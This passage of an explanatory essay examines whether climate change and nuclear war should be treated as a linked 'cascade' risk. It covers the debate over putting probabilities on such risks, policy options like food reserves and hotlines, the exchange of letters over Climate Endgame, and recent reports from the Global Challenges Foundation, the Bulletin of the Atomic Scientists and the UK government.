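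The conclusion changes if the risk is high now but will later fall to a low level, a scenario known as the time of perils. Many people who give high estimates believe this, but it is a separate claim that needs its own defence. Thorstad's argument does not affect whether nuclear war ranks above climate change, but it does mean that a high estimate alone does not show that reducing the risk matters more than anything else.

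### The case for using them

Defenders of quantification reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same judgements. A government that spends more on pandemics than on nuclear war has ranked them, whether or not anyone wrote down a probability. Halstead argues that a model makes such judgements precise and shows people where they disagree. He admits that numbers can look more precise than they are, and that readers may fixate on the results of a bad model.

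Describing odds in words can also mislead. Williams and colleagues give the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought had a 30% chance of success. The Chiefs told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that forecasts became less accurate when precise numbers were replaced with broad ranges, which is evidence that the precision carries information.

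Evidence of forecasters' accuracy comes mostly from questions that are answered within a few years. It supports giving numbers for the chance of a war, but gives much less support for an estimate such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanent collapse, where nobody can check a forecaster's record. For the later links in the cascade, giving a range and stating its assumptions is more honest than giving a single figure.

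Two people who both think nuclear war poses a 1% risk of unrecoverable collapse by 2100 can still disagree about how likely survivors would be to rebuild. If one accepts the nuclear experts' estimate of an 8% chance of a catastrophe, they must think that one in eight such catastrophes would be permanent. If the other accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 4%, they must think that one in four would be.

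## What separate treatment would change in research and policy

Governments and funders could decide to treat climate–nuclear cascades as a risk in their own right without first agreeing on a probability. The decision would be about who studies the links between the two dangers, who pays for the work, and which officials have to plan for it. It could involve any of four changes:

- a research programme on the links themselves
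- a separate line in national risk registers, the lists of possible disasters that governments keep so that someone prepares for each one
- money reserved for the subject, so that researchers need not present it as a climate project or a nuclear one
- joint planning, in which the officials responsible for climate adaptation and for nuclear crises work from the same scenarios

Double counting matters less in a risk register than in a list like Ord's, because nobody adds up the entries in a register. A register is meant to make some department responsible for each risk, and two departments can sensibly prepare for the same flood. But its scenarios must be specific enough to plan for. "Two failed monsoons during a standoff between India and Pakistan" might be specific enough, but "climate change leads to nuclear war" is too vague.

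### Who would study the links

Research on nuclear winter already combines climate science and nuclear studies, and it has rival models, a review by the National Academies and now a UN panel. Research on how climate stress affects the danger of nuclear war has nothing similar. Specialists in each field have good reason to stay within their training, but they can then assume that the other field has covered the rest.

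Some of the missing studies would be cheap. Williams and colleagues asked experts how an invasion of Taiwan would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Experts could be asked the same question about a dry spring on the Chenab during a crisis between India and Pakistan, with the two countries still not sharing river data. Researchers who simulate harvests after a nuclear war could also start from a world 2 °C warmer and keep the simulation running for decades after the soot clears. If the warming made little difference, planners could stop worrying about it.

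Kemp and colleagues proposed a research agenda with four strands: extreme states of the Earth system, mass illness and death, the fragility of societies, and "integrated catastrophe assessments" that would combine the first three with other global dangers. The last strand comes closest to a programme on cascades, but the agenda is written mostly from a climate perspective. They name famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by animals such as mosquitoes as the likely main causes of death, and say little about how a conflict might become nuclear.

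### Measures that help whatever starts the chain

One practical argument for planning across the two fields is that some precautions, such as food reserves, work against both dangers. An extra reserve equal to a tenth of the world's annual food supply, or about five weeks' worth, would cover a 10% loss from simultaneous droughts for a year. If people also ate half of the usual animal feed, it would cover the shortfall for about 20 months after a nuclear war that produced 16 million tonnes of soot. After the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, it would run out in about seven weeks. All this assumes that countries would share the reserve, but many banned food exports in 2008.

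Crisis communication is another example. In the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report, Wilfred Wan, who runs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, recommends hotlines, advance notifications and exchanges of information. These would be as useful in a standoff that began with a drought as in one that began with a terrorist attack.

This argument supports reserves and hotlines more strongly than it supports separate treatment. If a hotline works whatever caused the crisis, officials can justify it without mentioning cascades. Separate treatment would add most through measures that people in one field would overlook or undervalue. For instance, a water ministry might see the exchange of river data between India and Pakistan as a technical matter, when it could also prevent a nuclear crisis. Governments could store seed for the cold of a nuclear winter and for the heat that would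 follow, and military staff could rehearse a border crisis in a year of failed harvests.

### Upstream causes and direct work

Halstead objects that anyone who wants to prevent war between rival powers should work on relations between those powers, not on upstream causes such as climate change. Climate change already receives far more money than nuclear risk, and the MacArthur Foundation widened the gap when it withdrew from nuclear funding. An extra dollar should therefore do more good in the nuclear field, unless the remaining projects there are much worse.

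The earlier illustration assumed an 11% chance of war and a 2% chance that such a war ends in unrecoverable collapse, which gives an existential risk of 0.22%. Reducing the chance of war by a tenth would lower that risk to 0.198%, a drop of 0.022 percentage points. Reducing climate damage by a tenth would lower both chances slightly, to 10.9% and 1.9%, and the risk would fall by 0.013 points. On these invented numbers, direct work on war is the better choice unless it costs more than 1.7 times as much as the climate work. Cutting climate damage by a tenth means changing a good part of the world's energy system, so the direct work would very probably be cheaper.

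Timing is another reason to work on nuclear risk directly. Emission cuts made now would mostly affect temperatures in the second half of the century, while a nuclear war could start in any year. Adaptation, such as better irrigation in Pakistan, could help sooner.

The weak point in Halstead's argument is that nobody knows how to reduce the chance of war by a tenth. Physicists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but nobody can estimate how much a round of talks reduces the risk of war. The United States and Russia failed to replace New START despite having strong reasons to talk, and more money for peace organisations might not have changed that.

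His argument also concerns cutting emissions to prevent war, and governments have many other reasons to cut them. It does not count against a modest budget for research on the links, which would cost very little compared with either field. It is weakest on recovery after a war, where the damaged climate would be a direct cause of the survivors' difficulties.

A vague category could also make it harder to set priorities. The Global Challenges Foundation's report concludes that because risks are connected, governments need a different kind of global governance. It then describes projects such as reforming the UN Charter, making ecocide an international crime, regulating autonomous weapons and appointing a UN commissioner for future generations. Each may be worthwhile, but a minister with money for only one could not tell from the report which to choose. To avoid this problem, a programme on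 cascades would need a narrower aim, such as finding out how drought affects decisions in a nuclear crisis.

### The exchange over *Climate Endgame*

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Climate Endgame* in August 2022 and later printed several critical letters with replies. The critics mostly agreed that scientists should study the worst cases, but disagreed about whether scientists already study them enough and whether the results could do harm.

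Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, argued that climate research already overemphasises extremes. The highest emissions pathway, which they consider implausible, accounts for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. They also rejected the pathway behind Kemp and colleagues' maps of extreme heat, because it assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy in 2100. They preferred a high-end pathway with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, for which economic studies project losses of roughly 2% to 15% of world income. Even with pessimistic assumptions about growth, average income would more than double in most countries. They still thought researchers should explore unlikely global catastrophes at that level of warming.

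Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting mentions of emissions pathways is a poor measure of research on catastrophe. Both sides can be right. Many researchers have fed the highest pathway into a model of crop yields, for example, which would exaggerate the likely damage. But very few have asked whether the resulting crop losses could bring down governments, which leaves the cascade argument untested.

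The reply also argued that Burgess and colleagues confused catastrophe with high warming. It named five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people respond. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%.

The arithmetic is right, since 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> is 4.9%, but the 99% is an assumption. The calculation also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe required failures in all five, the chance would be 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion. The chance for a climate–nuclear cascade must lie between the two, because high emissions alone do not kill a tenth of humanity, but a government could respond disastrously to moderate warming. Kemp and colleagues noted that the layers are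 not independent. If failures tended to occur together, the 5% would fall and the one in ten billion would rise.

#### Whether worst cases do harm

Burgess and colleagues warned that governments can use apocalyptic forecasts to justify bad policies. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In 2021 the Sri Lankan government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which worsened an economic crisis. Kemp and colleagues replied that modelling of nuclear winter in the 1980s strengthened campaigns for disarmament.

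These examples show that a warning's effect depends on which actions it gives governments a reason to take. Overpopulation forecasts gave them a reason to control their citizens, and nuclear winter a reason to limit their own weapons. A warning about climate–nuclear cascades could lead to grain reserves and hotlines, but a nervous government could also respond by closing borders or buying more weapons. How researchers frame their findings therefore matters, but this is not a reason to avoid the subject.

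Avit Bhowmik and two co-authors raised a different worry. According to Karlstad University's *The Climate Long Game* (2022), he feared that a research agenda on mass death could make climate change seem inevitable and lead to hopelessness and inaction. Kemp and his co-authors replied in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that risks are probabilities, which people can change, and that reviews comparing hopeful and fearful messages have found mixed results. They also cited a finding that worry is the strongest single predictor of support for climate action. That finding is limited evidence about the effect of messages, because people who already care about the climate are likely to worry and to support action whatever messages they have heard.

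#### Who should do the assessment

J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig wanted an independent government agency, like the US Geological Survey, to work on extreme climate scenarios. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp and colleagues conceded that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus tends to weaken its conclusions. But they doubted that other countries would trust an agency tied to one government, and saw no reason to choose between it and the IPCC. They also rejected planning in secret for measures such as forced relocation, and wanted ordinary citizens to deliberate about responses.

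The problem of trust would be worse for climate–nuclear cascades. An agency would need to estimate how Indian and Pakistani leaders would behave in a drought, and each government would have reason to contest the estimate.

### What international bodies do now

Kemp and colleagues counted fourteen IPCC special reports by 2022, none of them on extreme or catastrophic climate change. They suggested broadening a special report on tipping points, already proposed for the panel's seventh assessment, to cover catastrophic climate change as a whole. One obstacle is that the IPCC summarises published research, and its sixth assessment had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to draw on. Kemp and colleagues hoped that commissioning a report would prompt the missing research, as the special report on 1.5 °C of warming did. The nuclear half of the cascade would still need other expertise,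 and the UN's panel on nuclear war studies the effects of such a war, not its causes.

The Global Challenges Foundation published its 2026 report in December 2025, with separate chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids. Its foreword warns against handling such risks in "isolated silos", and its conclusion criticises funders for often copying the divisions between institutions. The climate chapter criticises climate policy on similar grounds, but it lists the neighbouring fields as biodiversity, energy, food and finance, and leaves out war.

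The report also compares asteroids with climate tipping points. When the chance of an asteroid impact exceeds 1%, astronomers alert governments through an agreed international procedure. In early 2025 the estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 rose to 3.1% before further observations cut it to 0.004%. No such procedure exists for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. Kemp and colleagues had suggested a comparable "tail risk treaty", under which early signs of abrupt climate change would trigger stronger commitments.

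An alarm of this kind would be hard to design for a cascade because nobody can measure the chance that a drought will lead to war the way astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid's path. Governments could agree to act on things they can measure, such as low grain stocks or an unusually dry river basin in a region with a nuclear standoff, but they would have to accept many false alarms.

On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, closer to midnight than ever before. Its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), discusses nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI in turn. It links them through a shared cause, the decline of international cooperation, and calls nationalistic autocracy a "threat accelerant". It mentions the fighting between India and Pakistan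 but not water, and its recommendations address each danger separately. A shared cause is different from a cascade. If bad leadership worsens both climate change and the risk of nuclear war, better leadership would reduce both, even if drought had no effect on the chance of war.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* treats climate change, technology, geopolitics and population change as the four "structural forces" that influence other global risks. This is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor, though without his probability estimates.

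### Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse

The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (January 2026) comes closer to the cascade argument. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, it is a shortened version of an assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers on threats to the country. It says that the cascading effects of ecological damage are "likely" to include conflict, migration and more competition between states for resources. In British intelligence reports, "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%.

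The government had moderate confidence in that judgement, although the same document reports less confidence about security risks than about human costs. According to Westminster Brief's *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse* (2026), the study describes a reasonable worst case, and the environment minister Mary Creagh told Parliament that it does not make predictions. "Conflict" could mean anything from local fighting over farmland to a war between states, so the 55% to 75% range is very little help in estimating the chance of the kind of war on which the cascade argument depends.

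The published version does not mention nuclear weapons, but the longer one apparently does. ITV News' *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash* reports that the longer version warned that shrinking Himalayan glaciers would "almost certainly escalate tension" between China, India and Pakistan and increase the "threat of nuclear exchanges". BusinessGreen's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* describes a similar passage on tension, seen by *The Times*.

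"Almost certain" means a probability of at least 95% on the same official scale, but in these accounts it describes the tension, not nuclear use. According to the published study, the breakdown of Himalayan ecosystems would take between 50 and 1,000 years once it starts. The passage is evidence that intelligence analysts took the route seriously enough to write it down, but not that they could estimate its probability.

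Ministers have since fitted the study into existing plans. Creagh said in March that it complements the National Risk Register and that climate change and the loss of nature act as "risk multipliers" (Parallel Parliament, *Environment Protection*, 2026). In June a defence minister, Luke Pollard, said that its findings were informing work across government, including the National Adaptation Plan (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026). Neither approach lists cascades as a separate risk. Pollard's department also runs Britain's nuclear forces, so it would be a natural place to try joint planning.

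In the study's most practical finding, the UK government thinks it unlikely that Britain, which imports 40% of its food, could keep its people securely fed if ecological collapse led states to compete for food. A more resilient food supply would help after a bad harvest abroad, a blockade or a distant nuclear war, so ministers could start building one without deciding which of these is most likely.

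Assessments of related environmental risks are already hard to combine. In a comment in *Nature Climate Change*, specialists in climate, nature, health, security and finance warned that current methods can produce conflicting advice about how severe the risks are, leaving policymakers unsure where to spend money (Nature-based Solutions Initiative, *Experts call for better assessment of climate and nature risks*, 2026). A joint assessment of climate and nuclear risks would face the same problem, and would be harder still because governments keep much of the nuclear evidence secret.
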